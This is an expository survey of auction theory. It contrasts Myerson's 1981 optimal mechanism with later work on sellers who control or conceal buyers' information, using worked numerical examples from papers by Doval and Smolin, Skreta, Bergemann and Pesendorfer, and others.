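# Myerson's optimal mechanism compared with mechanisms that also control what buyers learn

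## Myerson's optimal mechanism and the information it takes as given

Mechanism design studies how to write rules of trade when the people trading know things that the person writing the rules does not. Its best-known result about selling dates from 1981, when the economist Roger Myerson worked out which procedure earns a seller the most from buyers whose willingness to pay she cannot observe. Myerson took the buyers' information as given, but in many markets the seller influences it. In examples from *Discriminatory Information Disclosure* (Li and Shi, 2017), a car dealer decides on test drives, an online shop decides which reviews to show, and the auctioneer of an oil tract decides which tests bidders may run. Later papers therefore let the seller choose what buyers learn as well as what they pay, and study how much more she can earn. Their results differ widely, mostly because they make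 different assumptions.

### The selling problem

Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) covers any number of bidders, but one buyer is enough to show the logic. His value v for the object lies between a and b. The seller knows only how likely each value is. F(v) is the probability that the value is v or less, and f(v) is the matching density, which is positive over the whole range. Economists call v the buyer's type, which is what he privately knows before the seller discloses anything. Both sides are risk-neutral, so they care only about expected value and expected money. The seller gives up c when she sells the object, where c is either the cost of making it or its value to her if she keeps it.

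The seller could use any of endlessly many procedures, such as posting a price, haggling, selling lottery tickets for the object or charging admission to the shop. By the revelation principle, she loses nothing by considering only direct mechanisms, in which the buyer reports his type and has no reason to lie. Any procedure can be replaced with one in which the buyer reports his type and the seller plays that type's best strategy for him. Lying would then have the same result as playing the original procedure as another type would. The buyer could already have done that and preferred not to, so honesty is his best choice and everyone's payoff is unchanged. A direct mechanism consists of two functions, the probability q(v) that a buyer who reports v gets the object and his expected payment t(v).

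These functions must satisfy two constraints. Incentive compatibility requires that no type gain by reporting another. The participation constraint requires that every type do at least as well as by staying out, which gives a payoff of zero. In Myerson's model, the buyer already knows his type when he decides whether to participate.

### Information rent and the virtual value

Write U(v) = v·q(v) − t(v) for the payoff of an honest buyer. A buyer of type v who pretends to be type w gets v·q(w) − t(w), which is the same as U(w) + (v − w)·q(w). So honesty is optimal exactly when

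U(v) ≥ U(w) + (v − w)·q(w) for all v and w.

Use this inequality twice for a pair w < v, the second time with the two types swapped:

(v − w)·q(w) ≤ U(v) − U(w) ≤ (v − w)·q(v).

The outer terms show that q cannot fall as the value rises. Dividing by v − w and letting w approach v shows that the payoff grows at the rate q(v), and hence that

U(v) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵛ q(s) ds.

This is the information rent, the payoff a buyer keeps because the seller must induce him to reveal what he privately knows. Payments do not appear in it, so the seller's choice of who gets the object and what the lowest type earns determines every type's rent and her own revenue. This is Myerson's version of the revenue-equivalence theorem.

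Now average over types. The quantity q(s) enters the payoff of every type above s, and those types have probability 1 − F(s). The expected rent is therefore U(a) + ∫ₐᵇ (1 − F(s))·q(s) ds. The seller's profit is the gain from trade minus this rent:

profit = ∫ₐᵇ [v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) − c]·q(v)·f(v) dv − U(a).

She sets U(a) to zero, the least that participation allows. What multiplies q(v) inside the integral, apart from the cost, is the virtual value,

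φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The subtracted fraction measures what the seller loses on higher types by selling to type v. Selling a little more often to types near v brings in v from a group of size f(v), but each of the 1 − F(v) higher types can now pretend to be in that group and must receive more to report their values truthfully. If the virtual value φ rises with v, a condition called regularity, the seller should sell only when φ(v) is at least c. A posted price p with φ(p) = c does this. In Myerson's example, the value is uniform between 0 and 100 and the object is worth nothing to the seller. Then φ(v) = 2v − 100, the best price is 50, and expected revenue is 25, although the buyer values the object at 50 on average.

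Without regularity, deciding separately whether to sell to each type could mean selling to a buyer with a low value and refusing one with a higher value, which incentive compatibility forbids. Myerson's solution, now called ironing, is easiest to see on a revenue curve. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) presents it this way. Let V(t) be the price that a fraction t of buyers would refuse, and plot the revenue V(t)·(1 − t). The virtual value is marginal revenue, the slope of this curve as sales increase, and regularity means that the curve is concave. Where it is not, the seller replaces it with the smallest concave curve lying above it and treats all types alike within each stretch where the two curves differ. In the survey's running example, V(t) = t⁴, the virtual value first falls and then rises, and ironing affects all t below 3/4. Revenue peaks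 at t = 4/5, so the seller excludes those buyers anyway and loses no revenue from the irregularity. With one buyer and one object, a posted price is always optimal, even without regularity.

With several bidders whose values are independent, the seller gives the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value (ironed where necessary), provided that virtual value is at least c. If the bidders' values come from the same distribution and regularity holds, this is a second-price auction with a reserve price at which φ equals c. The highest bidder wins if their bid meets the reserve, and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is larger. If values are uniform on 0 to 100 and c = 0, the reserve is 50 for any number of bidders n, and the seller keeps the object with probability (1/2)ⁿ. When the distributions differ, the bidder with the highest value may not win. For example, if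 one bidder's value is uniform on 0 to 100 and another's on 0 to 200, their virtual values are 2v − 100 and 2v − 200. The first bidder with a value of 80 (virtual value 60) then wins against the second with a value of 120 (virtual value 40).

Myerson's optimal mechanism depends heavily on the assumption that bidders' values are independent, as he shows with an example of two bidders who each value the object at 10 or 100. Their values agree with probability 2/3. The seller sells to a highest bidder at the value he reports, and makes anyone who reports 10 take a side-bet in which he pays 30 if the other reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. The bet is worth zero on average to a bidder whose value really is 10. It is worth −15 to a bidder whose value is 100, because he thinks the other's value is more likely to be 100 too, and this cancels the 15 he could otherwise expect to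 gain by lying. The bidders therefore keep no rent, and the seller earns the full surplus of 70, the largest possible expected gain from trade.

### Where the buyer's estimate comes from

Myerson defined a bidder's value as the most he would pay "given his current information about it". F is therefore a distribution of estimates, and the derivation holds whether the estimates are exact or vague. Myerson did not examine how bidders form these estimates.

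Suppose the buyer's value v depends on a state he does not initially know, such as the quality of the good or its fit with his needs. The seller commits to a disclosure policy, a rule that determines what signal the buyer receives in each state. After signal s, the buyer's expected value is his posterior mean, w(s) = E[v | s]. If he gets the object with probability q and pays t, his expected payoff is w(s)·q − t, so a risk-neutral buyer's choices depend on the signal only through the posterior mean. Choosing a disclosure policy therefore amounts to choosing a distribution G of posterior means. Myerson's formulas then apply with G in place of F, in their discrete form where G has gaps or mass points.

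Which distributions can she choose? Bergemann and colleagues take the answer from a 1951 theorem of David Blackwell, and *Monopoly, Product Quality, and Costly Information* (2022) credits the same observation to Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica. G is feasible if and only if it is a mean-preserving contraction of the true distribution F:

∫ₓᵇ F(s) ds ≤ ∫ₓᵇ G(s) ds for every x, with equality at x = a.

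The equality means that estimates are right on average, so disclosure cannot raise their mean. The inequality means that estimates are no more spread out than true values. For example, the average estimate among the most optimistic half of buyers cannot exceed the mean of the top half of true values, which is 3/4 if values are uniform on [0,1]. In that uniform case, full disclosure makes the estimates uniform too, no disclosure puts them all at 1/2, and many policies lie between. Most of these involve pooling, which means giving the same signal for different values so that the buyer cannot tell them apart.

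### A uniform example

Suppose the buyer's value is uniform on [0,1] and the seller's cost c is between 0 and 1. If the buyer knows his value, φ(v) = 2v − 1 and the seller's best price is (1 + c)/2. The buyer purchases with probability (1 − c)/2 and the seller's margin is also (1 − c)/2, so her expected profit is (1 − c)²/4. If they traded whenever the value exceeded the cost, the expected surplus would be (1 − c)²/2. The seller gets half of this surplus and the buyer keeps a quarter as rent. The remaining quarter is lost because buyers with values between c and the price do not buy.

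Now suppose the buyer initially knows nothing about his value, and the seller tells him only whether it exceeds c. If it does, his posterior mean is (1 + c)/2, and he will pay exactly that. The price is the same as before, but he now buys with probability 1 − c, twice as often, so profit doubles to (1 − c)²/2, which is the full surplus. With c = 0.2, the price is 0.6 in both cases and profit rises from 0.16 to 0.32.

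The signal gives buyers just enough information to prevent wasteful trade. *Optimal Discriminatory Disclosure* (Guo, Li and Shi, 2025) calls it the efficient partition, and the seller can label its two messages BUY and PASS. Every buyer who receives BUY has the same estimate, so no higher type can pretend to be a lower one, and the rent term in the virtual value is zero. According to *The Value of Private Information in Monopoly* (Saak, 2008), under plausible conditions the seller wants her paying customers to be well informed as a group but not to know their individual tastes.

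The BUY signal also improves on both full disclosure and telling buyers nothing. Lewis and Sappington (1994) were among the first to treat buyers' information as something the seller supplies. In *Supplying Information to Facilitate Price Discrimination*, they found that in a variety of settings the seller does best by offering either the best available information or none. Here, telling buyers nothing earns 1/2 − c when c is below 1/2, which beats full disclosure as long as c is less than about 0.41. At c = 0.2, telling buyers nothing earns 0.30, while the BUY signal earns 0.32 because it also prevents sales to buyers who value the good below its cost.

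This is the most favourable case for a seller, partly because she faces a single buyer. *Algorithmic Information Disclosure in Optimal Auctions* (2024) considers two buyers whose values are independent and equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The best signals tell each buyer only whether his value is zero. The seller then offers the object to each in turn at 1.5 and sells with probability 8/9, for revenue of 12/9. If both buyers knew their values, she could earn 10/9. Her revenue is 1/9 short of the full surplus of 13/9 because the signals pool the values 1 and 2. When one buyer's value is 1 and the other's is 2, she cannot tell them apart and sells to the buyer with the lower value half the time. Whether she falls short depends on which signals she may use. *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* (2026) gives a construction that extracts the full surplus, or comes arbitrarily close,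 with signals that are independent across bidders, although each may depend on every bidder's value.

The other reason is that the buyer starts out knowing nothing. Take c = 0 and suppose instead that half of all buyers know their value is uniform on [0,1], while the other half know theirs is uniform on [0, 1/2]. If the seller discloses nothing, the two groups estimate their values at 1/2 and 1/4. At a price of 1/4 everyone buys, but the first group keeps some rent. At a price of 1/2 only the first group buys. Either way she earns 1/4 out of a full surplus of 3/8. Disclosing nothing cannot remove what buyers already know, and the two groups will interpret any test she adds differently.

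### Seeing the state and controlling a test

In the uniform example, the seller takes the full surplus whether she observes v herself or only arranges a test that shows the buyer whether v is above or below c. The two cases are no longer equivalent once the buyer has a type of his own.

Li and Shi study private disclosure, in which the seller chooses the test and only the buyer sees the result. In their oil-tract illustration, the bidder knows his drilling cost, and the seller decides what kind of test drill he may carry out. No contract can refer to the outcome, so if the seller wants the price to depend on it, she has to make the bidder report it honestly. This adds a second incentive compatibility requirement. She also does not know how much a given result changes his estimate, since that depends on his type.

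A designer who sees the state can make the price depend on it. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2025) gives an example with a buyer who knows his value, either 1/2 or 1. Demand is low or high with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The value is 1 with probability 1/3 when demand is low and 2/3 when it is high. No single price earns more than 1/2. But the seller can offer a contract that gives the good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high, telling the buyer which applies only after he agrees. A buyer with value 1 thinks high demand has probability 2/3 and expects to pay 1. A buyer with value 1/2 thinks it has probability 1/3 and expects to pay 1/2. Both accept, and the seller earns 3/4, the full surplus, even though the buyer knows his own value. This is Myerson's side-bet with the state in place of the other bidder's report. A seller who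 controlled only a test could not use this contract, because she would not know which price to charge.

Doval and Smolin use the name "Myersonian benchmark" for the most a designer can earn when she sees the state, lets the mechanism depend on it and tells agents nothing. "State-contingent benchmark" is a safer name, since Myerson's 1981 mechanism has no such state.

### Four questions that divide the later results

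It matters who sees the state, when the buyer pays, when he may leave, and who controls the information. The uniform example is enough to show why each matters.

If the seller can charge before the buyer learns anything, she can offer an option contract, in which he pays a fee in advance and a strike price only if he buys. Suppose the fee is (1 − c)²/2, the strike price is c, and the buyer then learns his value v exactly. He buys whenever v exceeds c, and the fee equals his expected gain, so the seller again gets the full surplus, this time with full disclosure. The best disclosure policy can therefore depend on when buyers pay. Bergemann and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Information structures in optimal auctions*, find coarse signals optimal for a seller who cannot charge for information, while Péter Eső and Balázs Szentes (2007) argue for disclosing everything to buyers who pay first.

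The two schemes also differ when the buyer may withdraw. With c = 0.2 the fee is 0.32, and a buyer who pays it and then learns that his value is 0.1 would want it back. If the law or the shop's policy entitles him to a refund, the option contract fails. The BUY signal still works, because a buyer who has heard it expects to break even at a price of 0.6, but it too fails if he can return the good after learning his actual value. Guo and colleagues cite work by Wei and Green that requires the buyer's payoff to be non-negative after every signal, which rules out advance payments and leaves the seller with posted prices.

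The easiest assumption to overlook is that the seller controls the information. Li and Shi, like Guo and colleagues, suppose that the buyer can learn nothing about his value beyond his type and what the seller lets him find out. In *Monopoly, Product Quality, and Costly Information*, the buyer sees the seller's menu and then decides what to investigate, at a cost. If the buyer in the uniform example could discover his exact value for free, he would buy only when it exceeded (1 + c)/2, and the seller's profit would fall back to (1 − c)²/4.

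## The view that a designer who knows the state gains nothing by disclosing it

Unlike a seller who only controls a test, a seller who observes the state can make the terms of her contract depend on it. She therefore has no reason to tell buyers anything before they commit. She can earn at least as much by using her information only to set the terms as she could by informing buyers first, and sometimes more.

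### The state-contingent benchmark

Write θ for the buyer's type, ω for the state and v(θ, ω) for his value. His type may tell him something about the state, so let μ(ω|θ) be the probability that type θ assigns to ω. In the state-contingent benchmark, the buyer reports his type without knowing the state. The mechanism then gives him the good with probability q(θ, ω) and charges him t(θ, ω), both of which may vary with the state. An honest buyer expects

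U(θ) = Σ_ω μ(ω|θ)·[v(θ, ω)·q(θ, ω) − t(θ, ω)].

Participation requires U(θ) ≥ 0 for every type. Incentive compatibility requires, for every pair of types θ and θ′,

U(θ) ≥ Σ_ω μ(ω|θ)·[v(θ, ω)·q(θ′, ω) − t(θ′, ω)].

Both constraints need to hold only on average over states. In some states the buyer may lose money or wish he had reported another type, as long as he does not expect, when he signs, to lose money or to do better by misreporting his type.

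### The averaging proof

Suppose the designer discloses something first. In state ω she sends signal s with probability σ(s|ω), and then she runs a mechanism (q_s, t_s) chosen for that signal. She can replace this with a mechanism in which she draws the same signal but keeps it to herself. The buyer reports his type, and she applies the terms that would have followed the signal. In state ω his chance of getting the good and his expected payment are now

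q(θ, ω) = Σ_s σ(s|ω)·q_s(θ, ω) and t(θ, ω) = Σ_s σ(s|ω)·t_s(θ, ω).

If buyers remain honest, each type gets, on average, the same terms as before in every state, and the designer's expected payoff does not change.

They do remain honest. Under the original policy, honesty was the best choice after each signal:

Σ_ω μ(ω|θ, s)·[v(θ, ω)·q_s(θ, ω) − t_s(θ, ω)] ≥ Σ_ω μ(ω|θ, s)·[v(θ, ω)·q_s(θ′, ω) − t_s(θ′, ω)].

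We multiply both sides by the probability that type θ receives signal s and sum over signals. By Bayes' rule, that probability times μ(ω|θ, s) equals μ(ω|θ)·σ(s|ω), so the sum is the benchmark's incentive constraint. The participation constraint follows the same way. Disclosure therefore cannot raise the designer's payoff, whether she wants revenue, welfare or something else.

Disclosing the signal doesn't help the designer because it gives the buyer more ways to lie. A buyer who sees the signal can lie after one signal and tell the truth after another, so the designer must deter each lie separately. If he does not see it, he has to choose one report for all signals. The proof shows only that withholding the signal is at least as good for the designer as disclosing it, and how much better depends on the setting.

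### The demand example

The difference is large in Doval and Smolin's demand example, where the buyer's value is 1 with probability 1/3 when demand is low (L) and 2/3 when it is high (H), and 1/2 otherwise. To take the full surplus, the seller must always hand over the good and make each type's expected payment equal to his value. With payments t_L and t_H, this means

(2/3)·t_L + (1/3)·t_H = 1/2 for the buyer with value 1/2, and
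(1/3)·t_L + (2/3)·t_H = 1 for the buyer with value 1.

The only solution is t_L = 0 and t_H = 3/2, which earns the seller 3/4. Both types break even, and neither can gain by misreporting its type because both sign the same contract.

Now suppose the seller announces the state before she sets a price. In L she charges 1/2 and always sells, because a price of 1 would earn only 1/3. In H she charges 1 and earns 2/3, which is more than the 1/2 she would earn by charging 1/2. Her average revenue is 7/12. If she doesn't use her information, her best single price earns only 1/2.

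A seller who discloses nothing and posts a single price earns less here than one who discloses everything. Withholding the state increases the seller's revenue only when the contract also depends on the state.

In this example the secret contract earns about 29 percent more than open pricing. *The Value of Information Concealment* (2017) studies how large this advantage can be in general by comparing a seller who keeps her signal private with one who discloses it before setting a price. It finds that secrecy adds at most an amount comparable to the revenue from open pricing, provided that value distributions are regular and the seller can never pay the buyer. Both conditions are necessary. For instance, a seller who can pay the buyer can sometimes take the full surplus, which may be many times the revenue from open pricing.

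### Extraction through correlation

The seller can take the entire surplus in the demand example because the buyer's value is correlated with the state. The two types disagree about how likely high demand is, so a payment that depends on demand acts as a bet that they value differently. Auction theorists first developed this idea using the other bidders' reports as the state, as in Myerson's side-bet. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, characterised the environments in which a seller can earn as much as if she knew every bidder's willingness to pay. *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (1988) gives a matching result for a single informed party, with the roles reversed. A buyer contracts with a seller who privately knows her costs, and a public signal correlated with those costs arrives later. Under the conditions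 the paper derives, the buyer does as well as if he knew the seller's costs.

With more than two types, disagreement alone does not let the designer take the full surplus. He needs a bet for each type that breaks even for that type and loses money for every other type. Such bets exist if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. The demand example violates this condition if we add a third buyer who thinks L and H equally likely and values the good at 0.6. His beliefs are midway between those of the other two, so any contract that costs him 0.6 in expectation costs the other two 0.6 on average. Their values average 0.75, so at least one of them would gain by taking the third buyer's contract, and the seller can no longer take the full surplus.

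However, the correlation can be very weak. Suppose the value is 1 with probability 0.49 in L and 0.51 in H. The same two equations then give t_L = −11.75 and t_H = 13.25. The seller still expects 3/4, but she must pay the buyer 11.75 in L and collect 13.25 in H for a good worth at most 1. Few buyers would or could accept such stakes. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), an earlier paper by Robert showed that full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability. The 2003 paper adds that it also fails if payments can depend only on the bids, as they do in most familiar auctions.

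A deeper objection concerns how common such correlation is. If two buyers have different values but the same beliefs, they assess every bet alike, so no bet can separate them. In a model with a fixed finite number of types, a randomly chosen prior almost never has this feature, so full extraction looks like the normal case. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, trace this impression to the family of priors that earlier papers considered. That family is not convex, meaning that a mixture of two of its members may lie outside it. In a convex family, full extraction is generically impossible if the family contains at least one prior under which beliefs do not determine preferences. This dispute does not affect the averaging proof, which shows that the designer does at least as well by staying silent as by disclosing, whether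 or not full extraction is possible.

### One uncertain good as several goods

A seller can also do best by keeping the state secret when the buyer's type carries no information about it. Daskalakis, Papadimitriou and Tzamos (2016), in *Does Information Revelation Improve Revenue?*, study this case with online advertising in mind. The seller knows what type of item is for sale, the bidders know their own types, and a bidder's value depends on both. The seller may use any auction format, including several rounds of signals and bids. The format that maximizes revenue uses no signals, and the seller need not look at the item's type until the bidder has chosen his bid.

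They show that her problem is the same as that of selling several goods at once. Let the item be of type i with probability p(i) and be worth v(i) to the buyer if it is. Suppose he chooses an option that gives him an item of type i with probability q(i) for a payment t(i). He expects

Σ_i p(i)·v(i)·q(i) − Σ_i p(i)·t(i).

Suppose a shop stocks one good for each i, and a customer values good i at p(i)·v(i) and any collection of goods at the sum of their values. If the shop gives him good i with probability q(i) and charges Σ_i p(i)·t(i) in total, his payoff is the same as the buyer's in the original problem. Every menu in one problem therefore has a counterpart in the other with the same revenue.

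Another example from Doval and Smolin illustrates the correspondence. A good is of kind L or R with equal probability. Three equally likely buyer types value an L good at 1, 2 and 3, respectively, and an R good at 2, 2 and 1.

| What the seller of the uncertain good does | What the shop does | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the kind, then charges 2 in either case | Sells each good separately | 4/3 |
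| Reveals nothing and charges 3/2 | Sells both goods only as a bundle | 3/2 |
| Reveals the kind only after the buyer has chosen from a menu | Offers the bundle and one good on its own | 5/3 |

The menu lets the buyer pay 2 and get the good whatever its kind, or pay 1 and get it only if it is R. The first type chooses to pay 1, and the second and third types choose to pay 2. All three break even. Revenue is still 1/6 less than the full surplus of 11/6, because the first type doesn't get the good when it is L, though he values it at 1.

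This result seems to conflict with that of Fu and coauthors, who found in 2012 that full disclosure followed by Myerson's auction was optimal, as Cai, Echenique and colleagues (2018) explain in *Third-Party Data Providers Ruin Simple Mechanisms*. Fu's seller, however, commits to a disclosure policy before choosing the auction, whereas the seller in Daskalakis and colleagues' model designs the two together. Similarly, in the demand example, disclosure raises revenue from 1/2 to 7/12 for a seller who can only post prices, but it no longer helps once the contract can depend on the state.

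The equivalence also means that the optimal mechanism can require a long and complicated menu, as it can when selling several goods. Simple mechanisms often do tolerably well, though. With one bidder whose values for the different item types are independent, the better of the mechanisms in the first two rows of the table always earns at least 1/6 of the optimum. Cai and colleagues show that this guarantee disappears if an outside firm gives the bidder a private signal about the item. The better of the two can then fall short of the optimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of item types. It is still optimal for the seller to disclose nothing before the bidder chooses. In the optimal mechanism, the bidder chooses from a menu of state-dependent prices, and the seller then reveals the item's type.

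### When disclosure costs nothing

In many standard settings, the seller loses nothing by disclosing the state. Suppose types are independent of the state and, in every state, the buyer's virtual value net of the seller's cost rises with his type. Doval and Smolin show that the seller can then reveal the state, run the optimal mechanism for that state and still earn the benchmark payoff. This result doesn't apply to the L and R example because the buyer who values L most values R least. In their advertising application, a platform knows how often users click on each bidder's ads. Under regularity and some conditions on the platform's own preferences, the platform profits from having these data and gains nothing more by hiding them.

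Fan and Shen (2024), in *Selling an Item through Persuasion*, study a setting of this kind. A seller knows the quality ω of an item. It is worth α(ω)·θ to a buyer of type θ and r(ω) to the seller herself. After hearing the buyers' reports, she invites at most one of them to buy at a price that depends only on his own report. He may refuse, and he pays only if he buys. Myerson's calculation carries over with one change. For a single buyer, with φ the virtual value of his type, the gain from inviting him is

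α(ω)·φ(θ) − r(ω),

so she should invite him exactly when φ(θ) ≥ r(ω)/α(ω). With several buyers, she invites the one with the highest virtual value if it passes this test. The invitation tells him that the quality lies in a certain part of its range. If the seller's own value rises faster with quality than the buyer's does, he learns that quality is below some level, and in the opposite case that it is above one.

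For example, let the buyer's type θ be uniform on [0,1], so that φ(θ) = 2θ − 1. Let quality α be 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the seller's value for the item, r, be 0.5 in both cases. The seller invites types above 0.75 to buy whatever the quality, and types between 0.625 and 0.75 only when quality is high. She can do this by letting the buyer choose between buying at a price of 1 regardless of quality and being invited to buy at 1.25 only if quality is high. Her expected gain over keeping the item is about 0.172. She would earn the same by announcing the quality and charging 0.75 for a low-quality item and 1.25 for a high-quality one. If she ignored what she knows about quality, her best single price would be 1, for a gain of about 0.167, so nearly all of the gain here comes from ordinary monopoly pricing.

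Fan and Shen contrast their partition of the quality range with Eső and Szentes' finding that full disclosure is optimal, noting that Eső and Szentes' seller does not observe the quality. In this example, though, the partition and full disclosure earn the same profit, so the results conflict less than they appear to.

Skreta (2008), in *On the Informed Seller Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion for a seller who has information about the buyers rather than about the good. For instance, prospective buyers of a company often submit non-binding bids first, and the seller then knows more about each of them than their rivals do. The seller may disclose any of this information, publicly or privately, before choosing the auction. Private messages look promising because they can make the buyers' beliefs correlated even though their values are independent, and Cremer and McLean's seller exploits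 correlation.

Skreta proves that when buyers have independent private values, the seller's best mechanism earns the same revenue whatever she discloses, and that this equals what she would earn if everyone knew all her information. The theorem assumes that each buyer knows what the seller has observed about him, that her observations about different buyers are independent, and that everyone starts from a common prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

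In the paper's example, two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], and the seller observes only whether each value is below or above 0.5. A bidder in the lower half has virtual value 2v − 0.5, and one in the upper half has 2v − 1. If both are in the lower half, the seller uses a reserve price of 0.25. If both are in the upper half, she always sells to the higher bidder. If they are in different halves, the upper one wins only if his value exceeds the other's by at least 0.25. (The paper prints larger cut-offs for the cases with an upper-half bidder, but these follow from its virtual values.) Revenue averages 23/48, compared with 20/48 for a seller who has no signals and 32/48 for the full surplus. The signals therefore raise her revenue by 3/48, and disclosing them to the bidders adds nothing.

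The theorem holds partly because the winner pays the lowest value with which he would still have won. A buyer therefore does best by reporting his value honestly, whatever he believes about his rival, and the same auction works under every disclosure policy. The seller also cannot profit from bets about the rival, because with a common prior any bet that favours her loses the buyers money on average, and they would refuse it. The correlation she creates does not help her either, since buyers with many different values hold the same beliefs. The common prior is essential. In an earlier version of the paper, Skreta (2007) notes that if priors differ, or if buyers do not follow Bayes' rule, the seller can disclose information so that buyers happily accept side contracts that are very lucrative for her.

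Disclosure does matter in some auctions and for some kinds of goods. In a first-price auction, Skreta's two bidders change their bids when they learn each other's signals, and if one signal is low and the other high, the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins. With several goods, or with values that depend on other buyers' information, disclosure can reduce what the best mechanism earns. In those cases, Skreta uses the averaging argument to show that disclosing nothing is optimal. Milgrom and Weber's 1982 "linkage principle" implies the opposite, that a seller should publish what she knows. But they fix the auction rules and assume that bidders' information is correlated from the start, whereas Skreta lets the seller choose the rules and assumes that bidders' information is independent.

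### Terms the buyer cannot see

The argument that disclosure gains the designer nothing applies only if she can make outcomes depend on the state, so it does not cover private tests like those in Li and Shi's model. She must also be bound by the contract. In the demand example, a seller who could misstate demand would always report high demand and collect 3/2.

Buyers must accept the terms before they can see which ones apply, and must stay bound by them afterwards. They must also not work out the state from repeated dealings with the same mechanism, a problem that Doval and Smolin's "calibrated" mechanisms address. These requirements matter little in Fan and Shen's setting, where the seller can earn as much by disclosing the state. They matter a great deal in the demand example, where a buyer in the high-demand state owes 3/2 for a good worth at most 1. If he could refuse after seeing the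 price, he would take the good for free when demand was low and refuse it when demand was high. The seller would then earn nothing from the contract, and would do better to announce the state and earn 7/12.

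## The view that buyers should learn less when information cannot be charged for

A seller who controls only the tests, samples and descriptions from which buyers form their estimates cannot use the state to set her terms. If she must also provide this information for free, her revenue depends directly on what buyers learn, and she often earns the most by telling them less than she could.

In the standard model, buyers have independent values and start with no private information. The seller commits to a disclosure policy and an auction. Each buyer privately receives a signal about his own value, forms an estimate, and may then walk away without paying. For any disclosure policy, the best auction is Myerson's, applied to the estimates instead of the true values. *Algorithmic Information Disclosure in Optimal Auctions* justifies the assumption that information is free by noting that sellers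 do not generally charge for advertisements or inspections. A seller who could charge for information would take the full surplus.

### Better matches and higher rents

Information helps the good reach the buyer who values it most, which increases the gain from trade. But it also makes buyers' estimates differ, and buyers with high estimates keep information rent. *Ignorance Promotes Competition* (Ganuza, 2003) illustrates the trade-off with a second-price auction in which each bidder is equally likely to like the object or not. If the object is worth 2 to a bidder who likes it and 1 to a bidder who doesn't, everyone bids 1.5 when nobody learns anything, and that is the price. When everyone learns their value, the price is 2 if at least two bidders like the object and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.25 with two bidders, 1.5 with three and about 1.69 with four.

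The seller therefore prefers to disclose nothing with two bidders, is indifferent with three, and prefers disclosure with four or more. With more bidders, the winner is more likely to face a rival who values the object as highly as he does, so disclosure leaves him less rent.

In Ganuza's main model, the object and the bidders' tastes are points on a circle, and a bidder's value falls with his distance from the object. Bidders know their own tastes but not where the object lies. The seller publishes a noisy signal of its location, and a more accurate signal costs her more. The signal raises some bidders' estimates of their values and lowers others'. For instance, when the owner of a company describes its culture, the company becomes more attractive to buyers with a similar culture and less attractive to the rest. Ganuza finds that the seller releases less information than is efficient, and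 releases more as the number of bidders grows.

### Informing one bidder and not the other

Ganuza's seller tells all bidders the same thing and uses a second-price auction. She can sometimes earn much more without these restrictions, as an example from *Algorithmic Information Disclosure in Optimal Auctions* shows. Two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability. If both know their values, the virtual value is 2 for a bidder with value 2. For a bidder with value 1 it is

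1 − (1/2)·(2 − 1)/(1/2) = 0.

Myerson's auction earns, in expectation, the higher of the bidders' virtual values. This is 2 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so expected revenue is 1.5. The seller can earn this by offering the object to each bidder in turn at a price of 2. If neither bidder knows his value, she earns the same revenue by selling at a price of 1.5.

Now suppose she informs only the first bidder. She offers him the object at 2, and if he refuses, she offers it to the second bidder at 1.5. The first bidder accepts half the time and the second always accepts, so revenue is (1/2)·2 + (1/2)·1.5 = 1.75. This is the full surplus. The object goes to the first bidder when his value is 2 and otherwise to the second, whose value is then at least as high. The first bidder keeps no rent because he gets nothing if he pretends that his value is 1. The second keeps none because he knows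 nothing that the seller doesn't.

The gain comes from treating the bidders differently as well as from withholding information. The seller could instead treat them alike and add noise, telling each bidder "high" whenever his value is 2 and half the time when it is 1. A bidder who hears "high" estimates his value at 5/3. At that price the seller sells with probability 15/16 and earns 1.5625 on average, which is more than 1.5 but well below 1.75.

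Bergemann and Pesendorfer studied the general problem, in which the seller chooses how accurately each bidder learns his value, whom to sell to, and at what price. They found that she should divide each bidder's possible values into finitely many intervals, called a monotone partition, and tell him only which interval contains his value. The partitions differ across bidders, even if the bidders are identical at the start. The seller can then sell through a sequence of take-it-or-leave-it offers, as in the example.

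The seller also never needs a partition that would make her iron the estimates. If the auction would treat bidders with different signals alike, she can merge those signals without losing revenue.

The two-bidder auction with values uniform on [0,1] shows how much each step can add.

| What the seller does | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Discloses everything and runs a second-price auction without a reserve | 0.333 |
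| Discloses everything and runs Myerson's auction, with a reserve of 0.5 | 0.417 |
| Discloses nothing and charges 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Tells each bidder whether his value exceeds 1/3 and offers the object to each in turn at 2/3 | 0.593 |
| Tells only the first bidder whether his value exceeds 1/2, offers him the object at 0.75, then offers it to the other at 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Full surplus | 0.667 |

The design that earns 0.593 is the best that treats both bidders alike. But unequal treatment does not always earn more. In the earlier example with values 0, 1 and 2, the seller could tell only the first bidder whether his value is 2, charge him 2 if it is, and otherwise sell to the uninformed bidder at 1. That earns 12/9, the same as the best symmetric signals.

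### Information and allocation as one problem

Bergemann and colleagues place Myerson's problem and the choice of information in a single framework. Imagine a seller with a stock of goods of different qualities and a population of buyers, each of whom wants one. A buyer who estimates his value at w and gets a good of quality x for a price p has a payoff of w·x − p. Rank buyers by their estimates from t = 0 at the bottom to t = 1 at the top. Let W(t) be the estimate of the buyer at rank t and X(t) the quality he gets. The most the seller can earn from these two curves is

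revenue = X(0)·W(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t)·W(t) dX(t).

Each small improvement in quality dX(t) that begins at rank t goes to everyone above t, a fraction 1 − t of buyers. Each of them pays what the improvement is worth to the buyer at rank t.

The seller's information policy determines W, which she can form only by averaging the curve of true values V over groups of buyers. Her selling rule determines X, which she can form by averaging the curve of available qualities Q or by discarding goods. Neither choice limits the other. The formula also covers symmetric auctions of one object among N bidders if X(t) is the probability that a bidder at rank t wins and Q(t) = t^(N−1) is the probability that he outranks all the others.

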